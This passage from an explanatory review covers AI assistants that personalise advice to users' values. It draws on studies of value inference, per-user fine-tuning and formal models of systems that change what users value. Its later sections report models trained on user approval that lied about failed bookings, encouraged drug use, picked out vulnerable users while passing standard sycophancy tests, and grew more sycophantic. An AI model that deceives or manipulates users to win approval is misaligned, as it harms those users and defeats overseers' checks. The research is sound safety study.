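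To get questions on which people with different values would reasonably want different advice, the researchers had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, and set some aside for testing. For users, they chose 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of values with the user's own, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. A third model judged how well the reasoning supported the recommendation.

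| Method | Match with the user's ranking | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompting | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering with targeted prompting | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| LoRA-DPO with targeted prompting | 0.52 | 3.41 |

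Demographic information made almost no difference. Giving the model two well-chosen values worked better than giving it all 19, but much of that advantage seems to come from telling the model what to play down. When the researchers removed that instruction in a separate test, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as for the full profile.

The AI judge rated the reasoning weaker in the answers that best matched users' values. Its scores fell from 3.97 for unpersonalised answers to 3.41 for LoRA-DPO answers with targeted prompting, while human readers' scores fell only from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalised values that differed from its own, because it scored advice favouring personal goals lowest. Advice was also harder to match to users who put power, status or wealth first, perhaps because the model is cautious and considerate by default.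 Even with an accurate profile, such users could get advice that leaned towards the model's own priorities.

Raters noticed the personalisation much less than these correlations might suggest. When 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the chosen values, targeted prompting raised the average rating from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. They did not rate the stronger methods in this way, or judge whether the advice fitted their own values. The study therefore shows that a profile can change which values an answer favours, but not that users would recognise the answer as closer to their own views.

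### Reading values from ordinary chat

Few users will answer 57 questions before asking for advice, but many tell a chatbot about their day. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested how much such conversations reveal about a person's values. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks, texted a chatbot called Day that had instructions to act like a curious friend. The instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days.

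The researchers' software went through each person's chats a few messages at a time and picked out the main topics. It stored each topic with a related part of life (such as work or family), a rating of how positively the person spoke about the topic, and the messages it came from. A language model then used the chat data to answer Schwartz's questionnaire on the participant's behalf, giving a reason for every answer. The researchers could compare the resulting 19 scores with the participant's own, and an assistant could use them like questionnaire scores.

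The model gave the participant's exact rating 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two random picks on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time, so the chats contained some information about participants' values. They revealed more about some values than others. The model came within a point on 79% of the items about achievement, but on only about half of those about wealth or public image.

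Some errors came from treating silence as indifference. One participant had rated the security of his country 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Other errors came from reading too much into small details. The model gave one man a low score for wanting wealth and cited a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. It also confused similar feelings, rating a shy woman 6 on avoiding shame because she had said she was "embarrassed to exist". She gave herself 3 and said she didn't much care what other people thought.

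Participants then saw two charts of their values, one from the model and one from their own questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought their own answers represented them better. The questionnaire can be inaccurate too. Of the other five participants, one had misread some items, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale.

Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions as if it were the participant. Some versions used several weeks of chat history, others only the participant's 19 questionnaire scores. On questions that participants had written themselves, they rated the chat version only slightly higher for being like them (4.83 out of 6, compared with 4.62 for the questionnaire version). On a question about wealth, they rated the questionnaire version slightly higher. The ratings covered both what an answer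 said and how it sounded, which probably helped the version that had seen the person's writing.

### Training on one person's choices

Per-user fine-tuning starts from ratings of answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated their replies. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on these ratings that stores ten "soft tokens" for each user. These are lists of numbers placed before the user's question as if they were words, although they don't correspond to real ones.

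Each user's soft tokens are a personal mixture of building blocks that all users share, so the system can learn about one user partly from others with similar tastes. A personalised version of DPO trains the mixture and the model together. Part of the training uses the user's own tokens, and part uses a generic set that serves as a sensible default for new users. The tokens affect every answer the user gets, but the user cannot read them.

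Two years later, 530 of the original participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was the original Llama model, the second was a version trained on everyone's ratings together, and the third added the personal tokens. The fourth had a description of the user in its prompt, based either on demographics alone or on demographics and a summary of the user's earlier preferences and chats.

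After seeing one reply from each model, participants chose the model with personal tokens 31.8% of the time, the model trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the model with a description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the model with personal tokens 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale, and the model trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like, and only about 1.5 points came from learning about the individual.

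The notes in commercial assistants may still be useful despite the poor result for descriptions. The models were small, the prompts were not optimised, and much of the penalty disappeared when the researchers adjusted for these models' shorter answers. The personal version kept some of its advantage after the same adjustment.

The qualities that the training rewarded are more worrying. On a ten-point scale, the two fine-tuned versions scored 0.5 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for inclination to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of both qualities. A system trained on such ratings learns what someone enjoys in a short conversation, which may differ from what they think a good adviser should do.

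Preferences were also hard to measure consistently. Participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time. Knowing a person's stated values helped only a little in predicting the favourite. Kirk and colleagues gave the model GPT-4o each participant's demographics, along with the participant's descriptions of their values and of the AI behaviour they wanted. Given the conversations as well, the model picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

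### Values that users state or set

Participants in PRISM-X were more comfortable with methods that asked them directly than with methods that inferred things from their chat history, demographics or psychological traits. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, methods that used explicit ratings or stated preferences averaged 74, and those that relied on inference averaged 53. Direct methods still have to find out what a person means by words like "honesty".

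Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, infer a person's values by recording what the person pays attention to when making a choice. They take from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that values are criteria for choosing that matter for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, which is only a practical requirement, but whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects something she cares about.

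In one method, GPT-4 interviews the user and drafts a "value card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. If the user offers a slogan, GPT-4 can ask what good thing the slogan is meant to protect. It can also ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it. The user then edits the card until she is satisfied.

Their examples include three cards that people might all call honesty. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another about noticing how words could mislead, and the third about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. Nora's card might list false beliefs that Tom would be left with if she stayed silent. Karim's might list signs that Tom wants company more than information. An assistant with these cards would have a reason to advise Nora and Karim differently.

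The researchers showed how cards can guide answers by having GPT-4 select the cards that suited each point in a conversation and use the lists on them to write its replies. They designed the cards to combine many people's values, and tested the interview with 500 Americans. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 89% felt the process represented them well. But the interview asked what a chatbot should consider when answering someone else, such as a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. People may want a stranger to hear a wider range of considerations than they would use themselves.

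A quicker method is to ask users a series of either/or questions. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes about ten, such as whether sarcastic humour is almost always acceptable or sincere language is better even when critical. Each answer moves the user along a scale. The system turns the results into steering directions like those described above, and can also store them in a readable graph with entries such as "prefers honesty over politeness in direct messages". Such an entry is easy to correct, but it could describe both Nora and Karim.

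Settings can also give a machine a character of its own. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated care robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medication. She acknowledges the reminder but does not take the medication. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose or alert a care worker. Its character consists of three settings: how much weight it gives to her autonomy, how much to her wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. It also has fixed rules and a set of cases judged by an experienced care practitioner. It breaks a rule only if similar cases support doing so and the action fits its character.

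When the missed medication was a painkiller, a robot set for autonomy and high risk reminded the resident again and eventually recorded the missed dose without alerting anyone. One set for wellbeing alerted a care worker after the resident had twice failed to take it. When the medication was insulin, robots with each of the four tested characters raised the alarm the first time. Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour in six versions of the situation, and only one of their 48 ratings was below 3 out of 5.

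The settings make the robot fairly predictable, but they can't express every reasonable view. No combination would make it report a missed painkiller immediately and let the resident decide about her blood pressure tablets. Someone who dreads pain and has thought carefully about the tablets might want exactly that. In this design, the care home adjusts the settings to suit its own standards, so a resident who disagreed with them would have a robot that behaved consistently but not on the basis of her values.

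### Why behaviour underdetermines values

Methods that rely on behaviour face a problem that more data may not solve. Alex, the user in Giubilini and colleagues' example, cares about her family but has a demanding new job. Suppose her assistant sees that she has worked late five nights running. It considers two hypotheses:

- A: she puts family first but lapses.
- B: she puts career first.

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Before the five nights, the assistant considers A and B equally likely. It assumes that Alex works late on any given night with probability 0.6 under A and 0.9 under B, and that the nights are independent. The probability of five late nights is then 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, under A, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, under B. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives:

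P(B after five late nights) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.078) ≈ 88%

That seems like strong evidence that career comes first. But suppose people who put family first lapse more often than the assistant assumed, and work late with probability 0.85 in a job like hers. Five late nights then have a probability of about 0.444 under A:

P(B after five late nights) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.444) ≈ 57%

Alex's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but the conclusion changes because the assistant has assumed a different model of weakness. With the second set of numbers, it would take about 35 late nights in a row to reach 88%. If the probability of a late night were 0.9 under both hypotheses, the assistant could not distinguish them however many late nights it observed.

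The assistant cannot tell from Alex's calendar how often she acts against her own priorities, because it would need to know which late nights went against them, and her priorities are what it is trying to discover. It could use figures from other people, but then its conclusion about Alex would depend on how often they do so. Acting against one's own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, is therefore a problem for any adviser that learns from behaviour.

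The result also depends on the assumption that the nights are independent. If one deadline kept Alex at work all week, the five nights are closer to a single observation. One observation with the original probabilities would raise the probability of B only to 60%. Both hypotheses may also be wrong if she simply needs the salary.

Other behaviour can help. If Alex turned down a promotion to stay near her parents, that would be hard to explain under B. Signs of regret are less decisive, since people who put their careers first can also feel guilty about it. Each new piece of evidence needs its own assumption about how values lead to actions or feelings. The chat study's model assumed that silence meant indifference, and per-user training assumes that a high rating is a sign of what the user wants.

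### How asking can change the answer

The assistant could ask Alex whether family still comes first. Her answer would give it evidence that her calendar cannot, but the question may also affect what she thinks. Participants in the value-card interviews told Klingefjord and colleagues that they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them. That benefits the participants, but it also means that the card may record a view they formed during the interview.

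The effect may be stronger when the assistant presents its own guess first. The man in Yun and colleagues' study who had rated national security 5 read the model's explanation for its score of 2 and replied: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." A woman who had rated caring for nature 5 saw the model's score of 2 and said she did care but was not doing much about it. She may have learned something about herself by distinguishing what she cared about from what she did, while he may have given up something he valued because the explanation was fluent. It is impossible to tell from their remarks alone, and experiments that measure people's values before and after they talk to an assistant are better suited to the question.

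Even showing people their own earlier words could influence them. When PRISM-X participants reread what they had written two years before about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their views may well have been stable, but approving a reasonable statement is also easier than writing a new one. A stricter test would have asked them to describe their preferences again before they saw the old version.

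The wording of the assistant's questions matters for Alex as well. If it asks whether her career has become more important to her than her family, she may be alarmed and decide to be home by six. If it asks whether she is proud of how she is doing in her new job, she may start to think of the long hours as her choice. She could answer both questions sincerely, and the assistant could still build a different profile of her values from each answer.

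## Why adapting to a changing person can reward changing that person

Alex's answers about her career depended partly on how the assistant asked. The assistant is adapting to Alex while she adapts to it, and this can change her values in two ways. First, Alex and her profile can move towards each other even if the assistant has no incentive to change her. Second, if developers train an assistant to earn high scores from its users, changing what users value can be an effective way to raise the scores.

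### Mutual adjustment without an incentive

A small invented model illustrates how values can move without any incentive. Let v stand for how much weight Alex gives her career relative to her family, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m be the assistant's estimate of v. In each round of use, the estimate moves a fraction a of the way towards her value, and her value moves a fraction b of the way towards the estimate:

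new m = m + a(v − m)

new v = v + b(m − v)

Adaptive preference modelling is the continual updating of a system's model of what a user wants. An assistant can also make a user more like its model of her, through many small influences. If its profile of Alex puts her career first, the assistant may suggest evening courses, describe her late nights as an investment and never mention that her parents are free on Sunday.

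Suppose her value starts at 0.6 and the estimate at 0.8. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, one round brings the estimate down to 0.74 and her value up to 0.61. They keep closing in until they meet at

(b·m + a·v) / (a + b)

where m and v are the starting values. This works because each round changes b·m and a·v by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays the same. The meeting point here is (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.35, or about 0.63. Swapping the two rates gives 0.77.

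| | Assistant adjusts faster | Alex adjusts faster |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | a = 0.3, b = 0.05 | a = 0.05, b = 0.3 |
| Gap after 1 round | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gap after 10 rounds | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Meeting point | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Alex's share of the movement | 14% | 86% |

The estimate becomes accurate at the same pace in both cases, because the gap shrinks by a fraction a + b in every round, whichever rate is larger. We therefore can't tell the two assistants apart from a close match alone. We would also need a measurement of her values from before she used the assistant, or some idea of how they would have developed without it.

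The model simplifies how people change. Alex might resist a description she dislikes, and an illness in the family could change her priorities more than any software. But the model does not depend on any assumption about what the assistant is trying to achieve, so removing bad incentives would not be enough to rule out this kind of influence.

### Reward functions that can change

Engineers usually describe training a system to achieve a high score with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays fixed throughout, which means assuming that the person's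 standards never change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of cognitive states of the person, Θ, whose members they write as θ (theta)
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state
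- a reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each cognitive state

A person's cognitive state is everything about them that affects how they evaluate what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change the person as well as the world, and the same action can get different scores depending on which version of the person evaluates it. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

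Judging whether a system influenced someone requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it makes their cognitive state develop differently from how it would have under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. The definition does not depend on intentions, so it includes changes that are only a side effect of scoring well. By this standard, Alex's assistant influences her whenever b is above zero, but it has no influence incentive because it has no objective.

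### When influence pays

In the main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist in the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at +10. The converted Bob scores a step with them at +100 and a step without them at −100. The example is normatively ambiguous because the original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories and the converted Bob always does.

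Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, where Bob scores each step by the values he holds at that step. The first conspiracy theory gets −100 points and every later one gets +100.

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy converts Bob and keeps him converted. The original Bob would have scored three such steps at −300.

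Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would accept the trainer's influence and object to Bob's conversion. If they are right, no general formula based only on the states, actions and rewards can give the correct answer in both cases, because these are the same in both.

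A defender of real-time reward could reply that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob makes his life go better. This assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale, which is disputed. The original Bob could try to block the conversion by reporting a much larger penalty, but the converted Bob could then report a much larger benefit, and so on without end.

Another of their examples is harder for the defender to answer. A person's original self gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, while the changed self gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over two steps, leaving the person alone earns 10 points, while influencing them and then doing nothing earns 0 and then 25. Real-time reward therefore favours an intervention that both selves reject, because the changed self scores both options higher. An assistant could likewise gain reward by making its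 users easier to please.

### Lock-in, and a poet who hates poetry

One apparent remedy is to judge everything by the user's starting values, since a system that ignores later changes of mind would seem to gain nothing by causing them. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "initial reward", and some ways of training on a fixed reward model come close to it.

One danger of initial reward is lock-in, where the system keeps a person's values as they were when it learned them and prevents changes the person would otherwise have made. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to convert him again if he recovers. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that had learned a client's attitudes might encourage an unhealthy way of thinking that the client was about to question. Relearning a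 person's values from time to time may not help, because someone whose values the system has held in place will report the same ones again.

Optimising for initial reward can also drive people away from their starting values, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he is a poet he will hate it and score each step of his new life at −10. The best policy by the original Derek's standards is still to push him into poetry and keep him there.

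The assistant would be serving an ambition that Derek no longer has. It would also have changed his values, although its objective does not reward doing so. Under real-time reward, it would have left him alone, because his misery would have lowered its reward.

### How far ahead the system looks

Converting Bob increased total reward only when the horizon reached three steps, so a short horizon might seem safer. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this pattern. It covers deterministic situations with two cognitive states, where the system can move a person from one to the other but not back. If the long-run average real-time reward per step can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

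This happens because changing someone reduces the reward once, while the gain recurs at every later step, so even a tiny gain can eventually outweigh the loss. If changing a person loses 110 points and gains one point per step afterwards, influence becomes the better policy after a little more than 110 steps.

Even so, shortening the horizon is not always safer. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it makes influence less worthwhile when the drawbacks come before the benefits, as with Bob. But it also hides long-term harms. Clickbait raises engagement now and erodes users' trust later, so a system with a one-step horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

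The best policy can switch back and forth as the horizon grows. In a case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as its appeal wears off. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. A video recommender may choose only the next video, but base that choice on predicted watch time for the whole session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can approach the policy that planning over the whole session would produce. An assistant could do the same if its developers scored each answer by whether the user came back the following week.

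### Eight objectives compared

No horizon is safe in general, so the remaining option is to choose more carefully whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score the person in cognitive state θ gives step t, θₜ is the person's actual cognitive state at step t, and H is the horizon. Each sum (Σ) runs over all steps, and the system maximises the sum's expected value.

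| Objective | Formula | Intuition | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Can reward moving people into states where they give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so any change that ends in approval succeeds |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | A system that ignores later changes gains nothing by causing them | Lock-in, or a change that the person comes to hate |
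| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · R(θ, t) | Use the values the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), if the probabilities of all sequences of θ match those under inaction | Forbid influence, then serve the person at each moment | Rules out good influence and may leave little but inaction |
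| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Still allows immediate influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | Serve the version of the person with the right outlook | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Σ R(θ, t) at least as high as under inaction for every θ, with no better policy of this kind for some θ that is no worse for the others | Help only in ways that every version of the person accepts | May allow only inaction |

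Existing methods only roughly match these objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them and can prefer one because it persuaded or flattered them. If users rated each reply during a conversation and developers trained for the highest total rating, the objective would be closer to real-time reward.

The examples of Bob and Derek show how much depends on the choice of objective. If Bob starts as his original self, optimising either real-time reward or final reward converts him. Optimising final, initial, natural-shifts or myopic reward pushes Derek into poetry. With privileged reward, the result depends on which self the designers picked. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone however the designers judge their different selves, and in these cases they do so by permitting only inaction.

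The comparison assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. A real assistant would have to infer all this from the same kind of evidence that left Alex's priorities unclear. Even if the assistant inferred everything correctly, it would still have to decide whose evaluation should count.

### Why the safest objective may permit only inaction

Under ParetoUD, the system picks a policy that is both unambiguously desirable (UD) and Pareto efficient. A policy is UD if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. It is Pareto efficient if no other policy could improve the result for one version without making it worse for another.

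The first requirement gives every version of the person a veto. The original Bob scores any conspiracy theory 110 points lower than inaction, so he vetoes all of them, however much the converted Bob likes them. Diana's case has the same numbers, so tired Diana vetoes every nudge. The trainer avoids paternalism, but it isn't very useful if it can never urge a tired person to exercise.

ParetoUD does allow influence when all the selves agree. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but they and the present Taylor all think either career would be better than staying stuck. The assistant may therefore encourage either one, so its arbitrary choice could decide what Taylor becomes.

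The rule is stricter in one respect for a more persuasive assistant. It covers every cognitive state that some policy could produce, so an assistant that can change its user in more ways has to satisfy more possible versions of that user. Inaction is also hard to define for an assistant. If Nora asks what to write to Tom, refusing to answer is itself a response and could affect her as much as advice would.

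Nora also wants to become more like her aunt, which is a preference about how her own values should develop. This framework represents that preference only indirectly, because the reward functions score what happens in each state but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score such changes could help capture whether influence respects their autonomy.

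A less strict approach would limit influence without forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes bounded influence, a constraint that compares how someone's preferences develop under a system with how they would develop under a baseline policy. It limits both the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step. For Alex, a limit of 0.05 per round would allow the assistant that moves her by 0.01 in the first round and rule out the one that moves her by 0.06.

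This would allow a few nudges to Diana. But someone has to choose the baseline and the size of the limits, and a tight limit restricts good influence as much as bad. Deciding which influence is good requires an account of what makes a change of values legitimate, and none of these formulas provides one.

### Training on users' approval

The Bob and Derek examples use invented numbers, so they show what behaviour an objective would favour but not whether training would produce that behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

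The conversations covered four situations. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, and telling users their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed. It also left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views when users asked about politics.

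The researchers had assumed that all users would reward such answers, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a personal problem. They therefore repeated that part of the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such answers. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as the original model.

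A personalised assistant's profile of its user supplies the kind of information that made that targeting possible. Paid annotators are less vulnerable to such targeting because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if developers train a separate version of a model for each user.

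The safeguards were only partly successful. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but instead tried to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

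These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can teach an assistant to find and exploit whatever earns approval, but weaker evidence that it changes users' values. The users who wanted drugs already wanted encouragement, and a traveller given a false confirmation still wanted to travel. The closest case to a change in values is the user who was unsure about a harmful choice, because training greatly increased the chance that this user would go ahead. But the researchers had arranged for the user to enjoy the result and give higher ratings afterwards, a set-up they call unrealistic.

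The conversations also had only one or two turns each. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are all small and old by the standards of late 2026.

Studies using real people's ratings have found less dramatic effects. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Kirk and colleagues found a small rise in sycophancy after training on ratings that people had already given to other chatbots. The model therefore could not try new behaviour on users and learn from their reactions, which is how the simulated training found its worst strategies.

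### Whether faster updating prevents lock-in

If an outdated profile holds people back, the assistant could update it faster. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explores this idea with a model. At its core, as in the model of Alex, the estimate moves towards the user's values at a rate λ (the earlier a), and the user's values move towards the estimate at a rate α (the earlier b). The user's values also move, at a rate w, towards the values that best suit her social environment, which keeps changing. The full model adds influence from other people and some random variation.

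The third pull, from Alex's surroundings, makes lock-in possible. In the two-variable model, Alex would have stayed at 0.6 without the assistant, so it could move her but had no change to prevent. When her surroundings are also changing her values, a profile based on her past can slow that change.

If the environment changes at a steady speed, the user ends up behind it by a constant number of rounds:

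lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is 1/w, which is 20 rounds at Tomašev and colleagues' default of w = 0.05. With the rates that left Alex near her own starting value (λ = 0.3, α = 0.05), the lag rises only to about 23 rounds, but swapping the two rates raises it to 140.

Faster updating helps because it keeps the estimate close to the user's current values, so the assistant pulls her back only to values she held recently. The researchers also simulated sudden changes in the environment. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and raising λ removed much of the delay. In a separate simulation, users under strong influence appeared stuck with outdated values after an extreme shock. But that simulation lasted only 150 steps, and the researchers' stability proof implies that such users would eventually catch up if the environment stopped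 changing.

As with Alex, the profile's accuracy is a poor test of influence. The profile settles at 1/λ rounds behind the user, whatever the value of α. With λ = 0.1, it is 10 rounds behind her whether she is 20 rounds behind her environment (α = 0) or 120 rounds behind it (α = 0.5). In the model, sycophancy makes this problem worse because users who can't tell that their profile is out of date keep relying on the assistant.

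An assistant that selects what its user reads can increase the lag in another way. Tomašev and colleagues consider a profile that also filters the user's view of her environment. At the default rates, where α and λ are both 0.1, the lag is 40 rounds without this filtering. If half of what she learns about her environment reflects her profile instead, their equations give a lag of 90 rounds.

The two-variable model partly supports the case for faster updating. With b held at 0.3, so that Alex is easily influenced, raising a from 0.05 to 0.3 and then to 1 lowers the meeting point from 0.77 to 0.70 and then to 0.65. At a = 1, the fastest sensible rate, the assistant replaces its estimate with her current value in every round. She still doesn't return to 0.6, because she moves towards the original mistaken estimate while the assistant is correcting it.

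Very fast updating also causes overshooting. When a + b is greater than 1, the estimate and Alex's value swap places in every round before they settle. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that rapid adjustment may produce oscillations. In practice, the assistant would react to Alex's behaviour rather than directly to her values, so it could treat her behaviour in one bad week as a sign of a new priority and encourage her to live by it.

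They also propose changing the rates as needed, so that the assistant reduces its influence and updates its profile faster when the user is out of step with her environment. If it only reduced its influence, the old profile would remain and pull her back later. But the assistant would need to know which values suit her environment. The model assumes that these are the right values for her to adopt, although norms can also change for the worse. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values could then protect people, for example against an erosion of human rights.

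Updating cannot fully cancel a constant pull from the developer either. In an extension of the model, the estimate also moves towards a fixed set of values that the developer has chosen. In the two-variable model, even a weak pull of this kind would eventually bring Alex all the way to the developer's values, because nothing pulls her back towards her original ones. Her environment would partly counter the developer's pull. With α, λ and the developer's pull all at 0.1 and w at 0.05, she would settle halfway between the values that suit her environment and the developer's. Tripling λ would reduce the developer's share to a third.

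Faster updating does not solve the separate problem of optimisation. Real-time reward already uses a perfectly up-to-date reward function, since Bob scores each step by the values he holds at that step, yet it still favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist. An assistant that updates quickly is less likely to hold its users to old values. But if developers train it to win users' approval, a current and accurate profile also gives it better information about which changes in them would earn more approval.

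## What experiments show about assistants and their users' values

Bob and Derek come from thought experiments, and Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit simulated users. To find out whether assistants change real people's values, researchers have to measure those values before and after people use one. They have done this for conversations lasting a few minutes. Two longer trials compared assistants with and without personalisation, but mainly measured how people felt about the AI and about taking its advice.

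### Conversation without a recommendation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether an assistant can shift people's values when its instructions forbid it to take sides. They randomly assigned 200 US adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group, 50 in each. Every participant read three real dilemmas from Reddit, one after another, and wrote advice for the person in each. All three people had to weigh their own interests against their ties to others. One had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but had a partner who liked their current city. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third had signed a lease two hours away from a family that relied on him for rent and for the care of a younger sibling.

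After each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, so nobody saw the same item twice. AI was involved only in the second dilemma, which participants in the three model groups discussed with their model for up to ten minutes. Each model was instructed not to promote any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, and its instructions named no values. The control group read a fixed text of about 350 words that combined the three models' restatements of considerations already in the dilemma.

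The main outcome was "personal focus", a participant's average score for openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average for conservation and self-transcendence. After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini, on a six-point scale. In standard deviations, which measure how much people vary, these differences (effect sizes, d) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The average participant in the model groups went from slightly favouring social values to slightly favouring personal ones.

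Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. Participants seem to have given success more importance without caring much less about other people, as their raw scores for concern about others hardly changed.

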